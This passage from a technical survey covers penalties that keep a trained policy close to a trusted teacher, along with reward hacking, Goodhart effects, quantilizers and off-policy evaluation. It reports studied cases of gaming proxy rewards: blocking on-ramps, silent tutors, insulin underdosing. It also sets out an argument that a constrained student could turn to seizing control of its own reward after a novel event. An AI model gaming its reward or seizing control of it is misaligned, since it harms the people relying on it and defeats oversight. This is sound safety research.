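Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, judge the student's departures by how much return they lose. In their experiments a student learns to drive a simulated car, and the teacher can take over the controls during training. An earlier method, EGPO, has the teacher take over whenever the student acts too differently. A cautious teacher that prefers to stay behind a slow car would then never let the student overtake. In Xue and colleagues' method,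 the teacher takes over only when

$$V_T(s)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_S}\big[Q_T(s,a)\big]>\varepsilon.$$

$V_T(s)$ is the expected return if the teacher drives from state $s$ on. $Q_T(s,a)$ is the expected return if the car takes action $a$ in that state and the teacher drives afterwards. The student may start to overtake as long as this doesn't lower the expected return by more than ε. The teacher also takes over when ten separately trained estimates of $Q_T$ differ too much, which suggests an unfamiliar situation.

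By the performance difference lemma, the return during training is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ below the teacher's, because each of the student's decisions loses at most $\varepsilon$ on average. With the paper's settings, $\varepsilon = 1.2$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound allows a loss of 120, six times the reward for reaching the destination. The guarantee is therefore weak, and it covers only the shared driving in training, not the finished student driving alone.

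The experiments are more encouraging. The student converged within 200,000 steps whether the teacher was good, average or poor, while EGPO's students did much worse with the average and poor teachers. EGPO did better on one task, balancing a pendulum. Xue and colleagues explain that the best action there is close to the teacher's, so small corrections are enough. In two walking tasks the best action is further from the teacher's, and EGPO did poorly. It also did poorly with a teacher whose actions were less random, because it then treated almost any student action as a departure.

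An operator could use the value test even without a teacher at the controls. Unlike a KL bound with evenly spread noise, a limit on lost value would allow a repair at grade 4 but forbid leaving the machine to fail. It would also let a student walk to the button in Tiger Door, since each step loses only the time needed to go there and back. However, a student could rewrite the whole manual one harmless change at a time, so this limit wouldn't help staff who want to recognise their schedule.

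### Dropping or resetting the penalty in language models

Before 2025, developers who trained language models on human preferences usually penalised distance from the starting model throughout the run. Some stopped doing this when they trained models on reasoning problems, because a program can check the answer and the model may have to change a great deal to find it. DAPO, a training recipe that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, omits the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. NVIDIA's ProRL, from the same year, keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the student.

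A language-switching task shows why a fixed reference can hinder training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, trained Qwen models to reason in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean or Thai instead of English. They first taught the model to mix languages, using English reasoning with 30% of the lines translated. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers, with a small bonus if the share of lines in the target language reached a threshold that rose in steps from 10% to 95%.

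Here, training is meant to change the behavior that the reference model gets wrong. Suppose the reference model chooses the target language for each line independently, 30% of the time. A student that always uses the target language is then at least 1.2 nats from the reference per line, or 120 nats over 100 lines. Wang and colleagues found that applying a KL constraint from the start slowed the switch to the target language. They therefore replaced the reference with the current student whenever the KL loss passed 0.2, and used a penalty weight of only 0.001.

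With the complete method, the 4-billion-parameter model was both correct and in the right language 32.3% of the time on one multilingual mathematics test, compared with 23.4% for the best alternative. When the researchers removed the resets and the penalty together, performance dropped substantially. They didn't remove one at a time, so the drop could come from losing either. The penalty may have kept training stable, while the resets only kept the penalty from preventing the language change. If so, a penalty with some other way of allowing that change might have done as well.

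### Does closeness preserve old skills?

A model that learns a new task often gets worse at old ones, and a penalty on distance might limit the damage. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) studied how this forgetting relates to distance. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Some runs used reinforcement learning with a reward for success and no KL penalty. Others used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given answers. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on unrelated tasks. Among models equally good at the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old abilities, while the fine-tuned ones lost much more.

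The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL from the starting model, measured on the new task. In one experiment, a small network first learned to classify clothes and to tell even digits from odd ones, then trained further on the digits alone. A curve fitted to the forward KL values explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. Reverse KL explained 93%, total variation distance 80%, and measures of how far the network's weights had moved between 34% and 58%. In the language models, forward KL explained 71%.

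Another test suggests that the distance matters more than the training method. For the digits, the researchers could calculate the set of correct labels that required the smallest KL from the starting model. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning tends to keep the student close to its starting policy because the student learns from answers it already gives. Suppose a model labels an image of a 4, and any even digit counts as correct. The starting model answers "4" with probability 0.6, "8" with 0.2 and an odd digit with 0.2. Rewarding correct answers raises the probabilities of "4" and "8" in proportion, to 0.75 and 0.25, which puts the model at a reverse KL of 0.22 nats from where it started. Fine-tuning on labels that are always "8" makes the model just as accurate but moves it 1.6 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove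 that, with a right-or-wrong reward and some assumptions that neural networks don't strictly meet, policy-gradient training ends at the perfect policy closest to the starting one. This tendency doesn't replace a bound, because the closest perfect policy can be far away. If the starting model is right once in 1,000 tries, the distance is 6.9 nats.

Other researchers had instead proposed that reinforcement learning forgets less because it also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry task. A method that sampled the model's own answers and trained only on the correct ones behaved like ordinary reinforcement learning, while a method that used wrong answers from another model behaved like fine-tuning.

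The link between distance and forgetting is less settled. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning moves the model less and harms other skills less. But across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52, which corresponds to 27% of the variation. Lambert calls forgetting directly proportional to the distance and quotes the 96%, but that figure comes from a curve fitted to results from the small digit network. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 27% assumes a straight line and uses KL estimates from 100 examples, and noisy estimates weaken a correlation. More seriously, when *Retaining by Doing* compared two kinds of fine-tuning, a larger KL didn't always come with more forgetting.

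These results support using the KL as a warning sign when a developer can't test every old skill. They are weaker evidence for a KL penalty, because the experiments varied the training method and the labels, not the strength of the penalty. An operator with only a few old tasks, such as running the plant in summer and in winter, would do better to test the student on each one.

### Several teachers

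A plant may have two manuals, or two technicians with different habits. The simplest way to use both is to limit a weighted average of the student's distances from them. With weights $w_k$ that sum to 1,

$$\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_k)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,G)-\ln Z,\qquad G(a)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_k\pi_k(a)^{w_k},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities of the blend $G$ sum to 1. The student is in effect staying close to $G$, but the term $-\ln Z$ doesn't depend on the student and grows with the teachers' disagreement. Suppose one technician replaces grade-4 machines 90% of the time and the other repairs them 90% of the time. With equal weights, the closest student does each half the time, and its average distance is still 0.51 nats. If δ is below that, no student qualifies. The teacher in Tiger Door causes the same trouble, because to a student that can't see the reward it looks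 like two teachers who disagree.

A more reliable teacher should get more weight. With 90% of the weight on the first technician, the closest student repairs 15% of the time and the minimum distance falls to 0.17 nats. It is hard to know which teacher to trust, and the answer may change from one state to the next.

Schmitt and colleagues gave their student a separate expert for each task and used population-based training to set each expert's weight. The student scored 73.8, compared with 56.9 with the single small teacher and 51.9 with no teacher. One expert was useless because rewards in its task, laser tag against one opponent, were too rare for it to learn. Its weight soon fell to zero, but the student still mastered the game, apparently by using what it had learned from the expert on a three-opponent version. The student did hardly better overall with separate weights than with one shared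 weight that changed over time, so gradually reducing the experts' influence probably mattered more than choosing between them.

*Distill What You Trust* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses three teachers that began as the same 3-billion-parameter model and then specialised in mathematics, code or following instructions. At every token, the method measures how far each teacher's predictions for the next token have moved from the starting model's, and gives more weight to teachers that have moved further. Raw distances would favour the code teacher even on mathematics prompts, where it had moved further than the mathematics teacher (6.33 against 4.08), so the method divides each distance by that teacher's own average.

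The student's overall score was 24.9 before training, and using the right specialist for each test scored 30.5. Training with equal weights raised the student's score to 28.0, and training with the new weights raised it to 30.0. When most of the training prompts combined two skills, the student reached 30.4 with the new weights, which is 98% of the gain needed to match the specialists.

The method uses how much a teacher has changed as a sign of its expertise. That was reasonable for three competent specialists, none of which had become much worse outside its own field. But a teacher that had learned something wrong would also have changed a lot, and would get more weight for it. The student also had no reward of its own to correct the mistake. For a plant with two manuals, past breakdowns under each would be a better basis for the weights.

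### What an operator gives up with each reset

Resetting the teacher changes what the bound guarantees, even if δ stays the same. In the lubricant example, a bound of 0.5 nats keeps the average between 90 and 110 ml. If the program makes the student the new teacher each time it reaches the limit, the average can reach 140 ml after three resets. The student is then still within 0.5 nats of its current teacher but 8 nats from the original. It could drift in much the same way under a trust region.

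The reasons for staying close to a teacher apply to a policy that people have actually used. The staff know the old manual's faults, and the plant has ten years of records from it. Neither is true of a copy of the student from halfway through training, so a reset during training replaces a familiar reference with one that nobody has seen in operation. Once the new schedule has run in the plant for a year, the staff know it and the plant has records from it, so it is a sensible teacher for the next student. Resets are therefore safer when the operator makes them after adopting a policy than when a training program makes them automatically.

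Small steps can still add up over several generations of students. To limit this drift, an operator can keep the original manual as a second teacher with a looser limit. If the limits are 0.5 nats from the current schedule and 2 nats from the original, the average amount of lubricant could rise to 110 ml and then to 120 ml. A third step in the same direction would exceed the 2-nat limit, and someone would have to decide whether the plant should still be held to the original manual.

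## Does staying close protect against a wrong reward?

Staying close to the teacher can protect against a wrong reward, though less reliably than the popularity of KL penalties suggests. Take the plant whose reward leaves out noise at night, and suppose the manual schedules only 1% of noisy repairs at night. If a night repair earns 2 units more than a day repair, a student trained on that reward alone will do every repair at night. With a reverse-KL penalty of weight 1, the best student multiplies the odds of a night repair by $e^2$, or 7.4, so only 7% of repairs happen at night, even though the reward doesn't penalize noise.

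This works only because the manual already avoids night repairs. *GARDO* (2025), which studies image generators, points out that when the teacher gives two outputs the same probability, the reward alone determines which one the student produces more often. If the manual had split repairs evenly between day and night, the same student would do 88% of them at night.

Closeness should also help when the reward comes from a model of people's judgments. This reward model usually learns from comparisons of text that the starting model wrote, so it may misjudge very different text. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observed this while training small language models to summarise Reddit posts. As the student moved away from its starting point, the reward model's accuracy on the student's summaries fell towards 50%, which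 is no better than guessing. Training can then produce reward hacking, in which the proxy reward (the one used in training) keeps rising while the true reward (what the operator wants) stalls or falls.

### The true reward rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a language model could move before this happened. Human judgments are expensive, so they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of those pairs, and optimised a language model against the smaller reward models.

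The true reward rose at first and later fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the reverse KL from the starting model, Gao and colleagues fitted one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the early gains and $\beta$ the damage from continuing. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and the reinforcement-learning curve at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. If the curves hold that far out, the student has lost its entire gain at 4 times the peak's KL with best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times with reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results at up to 10 nats.

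An operator who wants to set δ at or below the peak has to find the peak first. The peak came at almost the same KL for a language model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, so a smaller model might serve for a pilot run, although the researchers compared only these two sizes. But reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is little guide to a safe distance for the other.

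Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the student earned more proxy reward at a given KL but no more true reward. The penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings. If it holds more widely, a KL penalty protects the operator only by limiting how far the student moves from the teacher, not by leading it to a better policy at the same distance. The operator would still need people to judge samples from several distances to decide where that limit should be.

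*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments as the true reward and fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to the results. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) suggests that how a policy is trained can matter too. In theory, training in $k$ stages with penalty weight β, and resetting the reference model after each, produces the same policy as one stage with weight β/k. The proxy rewards were similar, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. Resets therefore helped with a faulty reward in this case, even though they let the policy drift.

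### More data supports only a little more distance

A reward model trained on more comparisons should allow the student to move further. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much further. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a fraction $p$ of the responses relevant. After $M$ comparisons, no policy within a KL of $K$ can gain more than

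$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The part with $K$ is the square-root limit on gains described earlier. The other part arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. There is no information about the rest, so the student can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

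If $p$ is 1%, the limit stops rising at 4.1 nats with 3,000 comparisons and at 8.7 nats with 300,000. A hundred times as much data raises the largest possible gain by only 45%. But $p$ is a simplification that an operator can't measure from a real dataset, so the formula is a better guide to how δ should grow with the data than to what δ should be.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak true reward depends on $M$, using a 70-billion-parameter model to supply the true rewards and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, a curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and a curve in $\sqrt M$ explained 80.3%. The data therefore support slow growth more firmly than they support the exact formula $\sqrt{\ln M}$. The researchers selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy.

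Their mathematical model doesn't explain why the true reward falls. Their proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons, so optimising it never lowers the expected true reward, though past some point it stops helping. The decline that Gao and colleagues found must come from mistakes that real reward models make but an ideal estimate would not.

### Rare outcomes with huge rewards

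Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked what a KL penalty can guarantee when the reward is wrong. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is the error. The answer depends largely on how common extreme errors are. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows, and light-tailed otherwise. A normal distribution is light-tailed, while financial returns are a standard example of heavy tails.

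Light-tailed errors do little harm if they are independent of utility. The best student weights the teacher's probability of each outcome by $e^{U/\lambda}=e^{V/\lambda}e^{X/\lambda}$, so it favours high utility just as it would without the error. Lowering the penalty weight λ then raises true utility, which can grow without limit as λ approaches zero if $V$ has no upper limit. The error only means the student must move further from the teacher for the same gain in utility. If $V$ and $X$ are both normal with variance 1, a student 2 nats from the teacher gains 1.4 units of utility, compared with 2 if the reward were correct.

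Heavy-tailed errors are a much bigger problem. Suppose that under the teacher, the probability of an outcome with a proxy reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so rewards above 100 occur once in a million decisions. A student that produces these outcomes 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the teacher, has a reverse KL of

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.000001}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999999}\approx 0.082\text{ nats}.$$

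The student makes the outcome 10,000 times as likely, but the logarithm of 10,000 is only 9.2, and it counts in just 1% of decisions. With rarer outcomes, the student can gain the same reward at an even smaller KL:

| Reward above | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Proxy reward gained | Reverse KL (nats) | Chi-squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | 1.5 | 0.082 | 100 |
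| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 | 0.0017 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 | 0.000027 | 1,000,000 |

If rare outcomes have extreme enough proxy rewards, a student can earn any amount of proxy reward by making those outcomes slightly more likely, however small the positive limit δ on its divergence from the teacher. If the extreme rewards are errors, the student's true utility stays near the teacher's even as its proxy reward grows, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

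The operator's loss depends on what the rare outcomes are. If the true return has a limited range, the square-root limit still applies, and a student 0.082 nats from the teacher can lose at most about a fifth of that range. A loss within that limit can still be serious. If the rare outcome is an explosion, the student would cause one in every 100 decisions, up from one in a million under the teacher.

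The theorem shows that such students exist, but not that training will find them. A student that starts as a copy of the teacher may never encounter outcomes this rare. A stronger search, or a teacher that makes such outcomes a little more common, would make the danger more likely to arise.

Kwa and colleagues also checked whether real reward models give heavy-tailed scores. They tested two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on random text, and the larger one also on 16,000 passages from a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for text that the larger model would overrate. If the chat model produced the best text they found in 1% of its responses, its average reward would rise by only about 0.02, but its KL from its original behaviour would be 13.35 nats because the text was so unlikely.

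This is reassuring about those two reward models, but a light-tailed reward only suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, and the search covered a tiny part of all possible text. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) defines a heavy tail differently, so its results may not be directly comparable. It studies rewards with a maximum of 1 and calls the tail heavy when many responses score near that maximum.

Light-tailed errors don't prevent reward hacking if they depend on utility. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence explains why true reward fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. They give an example in which utility follows a standard normal distribution. The reward is exactly right for outcomes with utility below −1 or above 1, and has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for outcomes in between. The error averages zero at every level of utility, but nearly all the highest rewards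 go to outcomes in the middle range with large positive errors. As a reward threshold rises, the utility of outcomes above it tends to 1, rather than the 0 given in the paper, because selection still favours the best outcomes in the middle range. Their conclusion that harder optimisation stops helping still holds.

Capping the reward is a simple protection against heavy tails, but it creates a new error when extreme results are real, as in share trading. If every loss beyond a certain size counts the same, training doesn't push the student to avoid a ruinous loss any more than a large one.

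### Limits on rare outcomes

The last column of the table suggests another remedy, using a distance that grows quickly when the student makes a rare outcome common. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes Rényi divergence, a family of distances with an adjustable order. As the order approaches 1, Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. At order 2 it is the logarithm of 1 plus the chi-squared distance, and at infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's. For the student that raises a one-in-a-million outcome to 1%, these three distances are 0.082, 4.6 and 9.2.

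A limit of this kind provably keeps the reward gain finite for a family of heavy-tailed rewards where a KL limit can fail to do so. In tests with artificial heavy tails and with attacks on the reward model, higher-order limits kept the proxy reward closer to the true reward than a KL limit did.

An older proposal, the quantilizer, limits the largest probability ratio directly. Jessica Taylor developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced it as an error-tolerant alternative to agents that maximise a utility function. A quantilizer ranks the teacher's actions by proxy reward, then chooses at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to the teacher's probabilities. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the teacher. If the teacher's expected harm of a given kind is $c$, the quantilizer's is at most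 $c/q$, however wrong the proxy reward is.

With $q$ at 1%, a quantilizer can raise the chance of an accident from the teacher's one in a million to at most one in 10,000. Its KL from the teacher is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Another student with the same KL could cause the accident 38% of the time. This is a strong argument for limiting the ratio of the student's probabilities to the teacher's when an operator mainly fears a single disaster.

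The guarantee is useful only if the teacher's own expected harm is small and $q is large enough to keep the increased harm acceptable. It also weakens quickly if the student quantilizes each decision separately. Ten decisions with $q$ at 50% can make a particular sequence 1,024 times as likely as it is under the teacher, so the operator should apply the limit to whole runs. Like a reverse-KL bound, a quantilizer rules out useful actions that the teacher never takes.

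### Comparing where the policies end up

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a guarantee based on chi-squared distance. It defines a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions the teacher visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the teacher. Under this definition, a student that gains less than the operator hoped has not hacked the reward if it earns at least as much true reward as the teacher.

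In one example, a few self-driving cars influence traffic among human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true goal is short commutes. The two are correlated when people drive normally. A student trained to maximize average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps never move.

Let $r$ be the correlation between the two rewards under the teacher, $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ their standard deviations, and $J$ and $\tilde J$ a policy's average true and proxy rewards. Let $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ be the shares of time that student and teacher spend on each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. The theorem is

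$$\frac{J(\pi_S)-J(\pi_T)}{\sigma}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{\tilde J(\pi_S)-\tilde J(\pi_T)}{\tilde\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_S\,\|\,\mu_T)}\right).$$

To see why, let $u$ be the proxy reward and $v$ the true reward, both measured in standard deviations from the teacher's average. The mismatch $e=u-rv$ has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$ under the teacher. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of $e$ over the student's visits is at most the square root in the formula. Substituting this bound into $v=(u-e)/r$ gives the result.

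Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and the student raises the proxy by one standard deviation. At a chi-squared distance of 1, the true reward must have risen by at least half a standard deviation. At a distance of 4, the formula allows the true reward to fall by up to a quarter of a standard deviation. An operator could estimate $r$ by having people score a sample of the teacher's decisions, but a small sample would probably miss rare cases in which the two rewards disagree badly.

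The theorem compares the student's visits with the teacher's because small changes in actions can add up to a large change in where the student ends up. In a diabetes simulation whose proxy reward favours saving money on insulin, a student gave slightly less insulin than the teacher at each step, and the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. A limit on KL summed over the whole run would also restrict this drift, but a limit on the average KL per step may not.

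The researchers trained students with several kinds of penalty. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better throughout.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| KL on visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
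| Chi-squared on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the disasters in the second row, but in the pandemic and glucose tasks the usual KL penalty on actions left the student only about level with the teacher. Most of the improvement in the glucose task came from comparing visits instead of actions, while the choice of chi-squared over KL mattered most on the grid. In the pandemic task, though, a KL penalty on the states visited, ignoring actions, reached −10.24, better than any chi-squared version. For a language model trained on human preferences, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between the KL runs.

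These results use the best weight for each kind of penalty, which Laidlaw and colleagues identified using the true reward. An operator with a faulty reward can't choose the weight this way without a separate source of judgments. Visits are also harder to compare than actions, so the researchers had to train another network to distinguish the student's visits from the teacher's and use its output to estimate the distance.

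### A teacher that only predicts a trusted policy

So far, the teacher has been a policy that the operator trusts. But often the teacher is a model that predicts what trusted people would do. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that keeping the student close to the model doesn't ensure that it stays close to the people.

Suppose the technicians never disable a safety alarm, but the model fitted to their records gives this a probability of 1%. The model is still a good fit, with a KL of 0.01 nats from the technicians' policy to the model's. A student that copies the model exactly is at distance zero from it but disables the alarm 1% of the time, so the student's reverse KL from the technicians' policy is infinite.

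A careful model has to leave some probability for actions that don't appear in its training records, especially in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues study this in an idealised imitator that gives a weight to every computer program that could have produced the records. A program $\ell$ bits long starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter programs count for more. Programs lose weight when they predict the records badly.

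Any program that predicts the technicians well can be altered to behave in the same way until some event that has never happened before, such as the first flood in the plant, and to maximise the reward from then on. Both programs have predicted the same actions so far, so no record can distinguish them. If the extra instruction takes $b$ bits, the altered program has $2^{-b}$ times the weight of the original. After the flood, the imitator therefore gives reward-maximising behaviour a share of at least about $2^{-b}$. A student that adopts this behaviour has a total KL of at most about $b$ bits, or $0.69b$ nats, from then on, however long it continues. With $b=30$, that is 21 nats.

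More records help very little because, although they rule out events that have already happened, another simple event is usually still to come. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the imitator gets more data, the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so a safe δ could also grow only extremely slowly. The argument matters for safety if near-maximal reward requires something harmful, such as seizing control of the reward itself, and the student is capable enough to find it.

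No real system is an ideal imitator of this kind, so the researchers tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The student policy and Mixtral continued a conversation between a tutor and a pupil, with the student policy writing the tutor's lines and Mixtral writing the pupil's. A separate program rated how positive the pupil's replies were, and higher ratings gave the student policy more reward. Mixtral was also the policy that the student policy had to stay close to, within a limit of 10 or 20 nats for a whole transcript of 256 tokens.

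The trained tutors often said nothing. An empty reply from the pupil counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so the tutor could reliably get that reward if both stayed silent. The first few silences used much of the tutor's KL limit. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to more silence, so continuing added little KL. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total limit. A per-token average would hide this, because 10 nats over the whole transcript is only 0.04 nats per token.

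GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the untrained model's tutoring above that of the 10-nat policies 85% of the time, and above that of the 20-nat policies 89% of the time. The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because it had learned too little. It supports the claim that a student can exploit simple patterns its teacher fails to rule out, but it doesn't show that reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general, since silence would be simple under any reward.

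Limiting total variation instead of KL would give less protection against a wrong reward, even with a perfect teacher. Under a total-variation limit, the student that maximises expected reward raises the probability only of the actions with the highest expected reward. These can include actions the teacher never takes, which a reverse-KL limit would forbid.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps every explanation of the records that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1 wherever the explanations disagree, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a human for help. As long as the true policy is among the plausible explanations, the imitator never gives an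 action more probability than the trusted people would. Any student within δ of this imitator is then also within δ of those people.

The drawback is that people have to remain available to answer. An earlier theorem guarantees that the probability of asking falls to zero, because the sum of its cubes over all time is finite. That still allows many requests: if the probability at decision $t$ were $t^{-0.4}$, the imitator would ask about 420 times in the first 10,000 decisions. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. An obvious approximation is to train several models and take the lowest probability, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend it where mistakes could be catastrophic, since all the models might fail to account for the same possibility.

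### Relying less on uncertain rewards

Another approach is to reduce the influence of rewards that look unreliable. SignCert-PO, the method that Ono and colleagues propose, does this without retraining the reward model. The student writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. For each answer, the method calculates the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would move the answer to the other side of the average. If $A$ is the answer's reward minus the group average, $h$ is the reward model's internal description of the answer, and $\bar h$ is the group's average description, that smallest change is

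$$\Delta=\frac{|A|}{\lVert h-\bar h\rVert}.$$

The method then multiplies the answer's influence on training by $1-\epsilon/\Delta$, where ε sets how cautious the method is. With ε at 0.5, an answer with Δ = 2 keeps three quarters of its influence. For an answer with Δ = 0.4, the multiplier is −0.25, so training pushes the answer's probability in the opposite direction to the one it otherwise would, and a quarter as strongly.

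In the Reddit task, a larger reward model compared the trained models' summaries with ones written by people. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with SignCert-PO won 60% of these comparisons, against 21% for ordinary training with the same KL penalty. For a different model with 1.5 billion parameters, the two methods were about equal at 66% and 67%, and a rival method reached 78%. On a set of general instructions, ordinary training lowered that model's win rate from 38% to 27%, while SignCert-PO raised it to 49%.

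SignCert-PO increased the true reward achieved at a given distance, which Gao and colleagues' KL penalty did not. An ordinary run stopped at its best point, around 100 nats, would still have achieved less true reward than SignCert-PO reached by the end. But SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty. When the penalty weight was only 0.001, the true reward collapsed under both methods. Ono and colleagues also chose each method's settings using the larger reward model's judgments, which again stand in for a true reward that an operator may not have.

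Reweighting can't correct a reward that is consistently wrong. A program that checks answers may, for instance, accept a wrong answer as readily as a right one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that no method using only the program's verdicts can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers. If the program accepts two kinds of answer and only one kind is correct, the training records look the same whichever kind it is, so an adjustment that helps in one case does harm in the other.

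The proof also covers KL penalties, but it assumes nothing about which answers are correct, so it includes cases where the teacher is usually wrong. An operator who trusts the teacher has some information that the proof leaves out, and limiting how far the student can move from the teacher makes use of it. If the operator doesn't trust the teacher much, someone has to check a sample of the accepted answers. In the paper's language-model experiment, training on the verdicts alone raised the reward while correctness fell, and a correction based on such checks reversed the decline.

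## How can an operator check the new policy before adopting it?

The easiest check is off-policy evaluation, which uses existing records of the teacher's runs to estimate how the student would perform. It works only if the two policies make the same choices fairly often, so an operator can learn more in advance about a student that stays close to the teacher.

### Reweighting old records

Suppose the logs hold 1,000 occasions on which a machine reached grade 4. The technician replaced the machine 900 times, at a cost of 6 each, and repaired it 100 times, at an average cost of 0.67. The student would choose each action half the time, which makes repairs five times as common as in the logs and replacements 0.56 times as common. If the operator multiplies each logged cost by the factor for its action and averages over the 1,000 occasions, the result is 3.33, the average cost under the student.

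These ratios are *importance weights*. For a whole run, the weight is the product of the ratios at each decision, and the estimated return is the weighted average over the $n$ logged runs:

$$w(\tau)=\prod_t\frac{\pi_S(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_T(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat J(\pi_S)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(\tau_i)\,G(\tau_i).$$

The estimate is right on average if the teacher gives some probability to everything the student does, but a few runs that the teacher rarely produces can dominate it. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, measure the resulting loss of precision by the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of the student's own runs that would give an equally precise estimate:

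$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+\chi^2(P_S\,\|\,P_T)}.$$

In the grade-4 example the chi-squared distance is 1.78, so the 1,000 records are worth 360. Over a run, the factors $1+\chi^2$ from each step are multiplied together. The table shows what 10,000 logged runs of 50 steps are worth if the distance is the same in every state. The last column shows how much to subtract from the estimate for 95% confidence, as a share of the largest possible return. It comes from a lower bound that Metelli and colleagues prove.

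| Chi-squared distance per step | Effective number of runs | Amount to subtract |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 4% |
| 0.01 | 6,080 | 6% |
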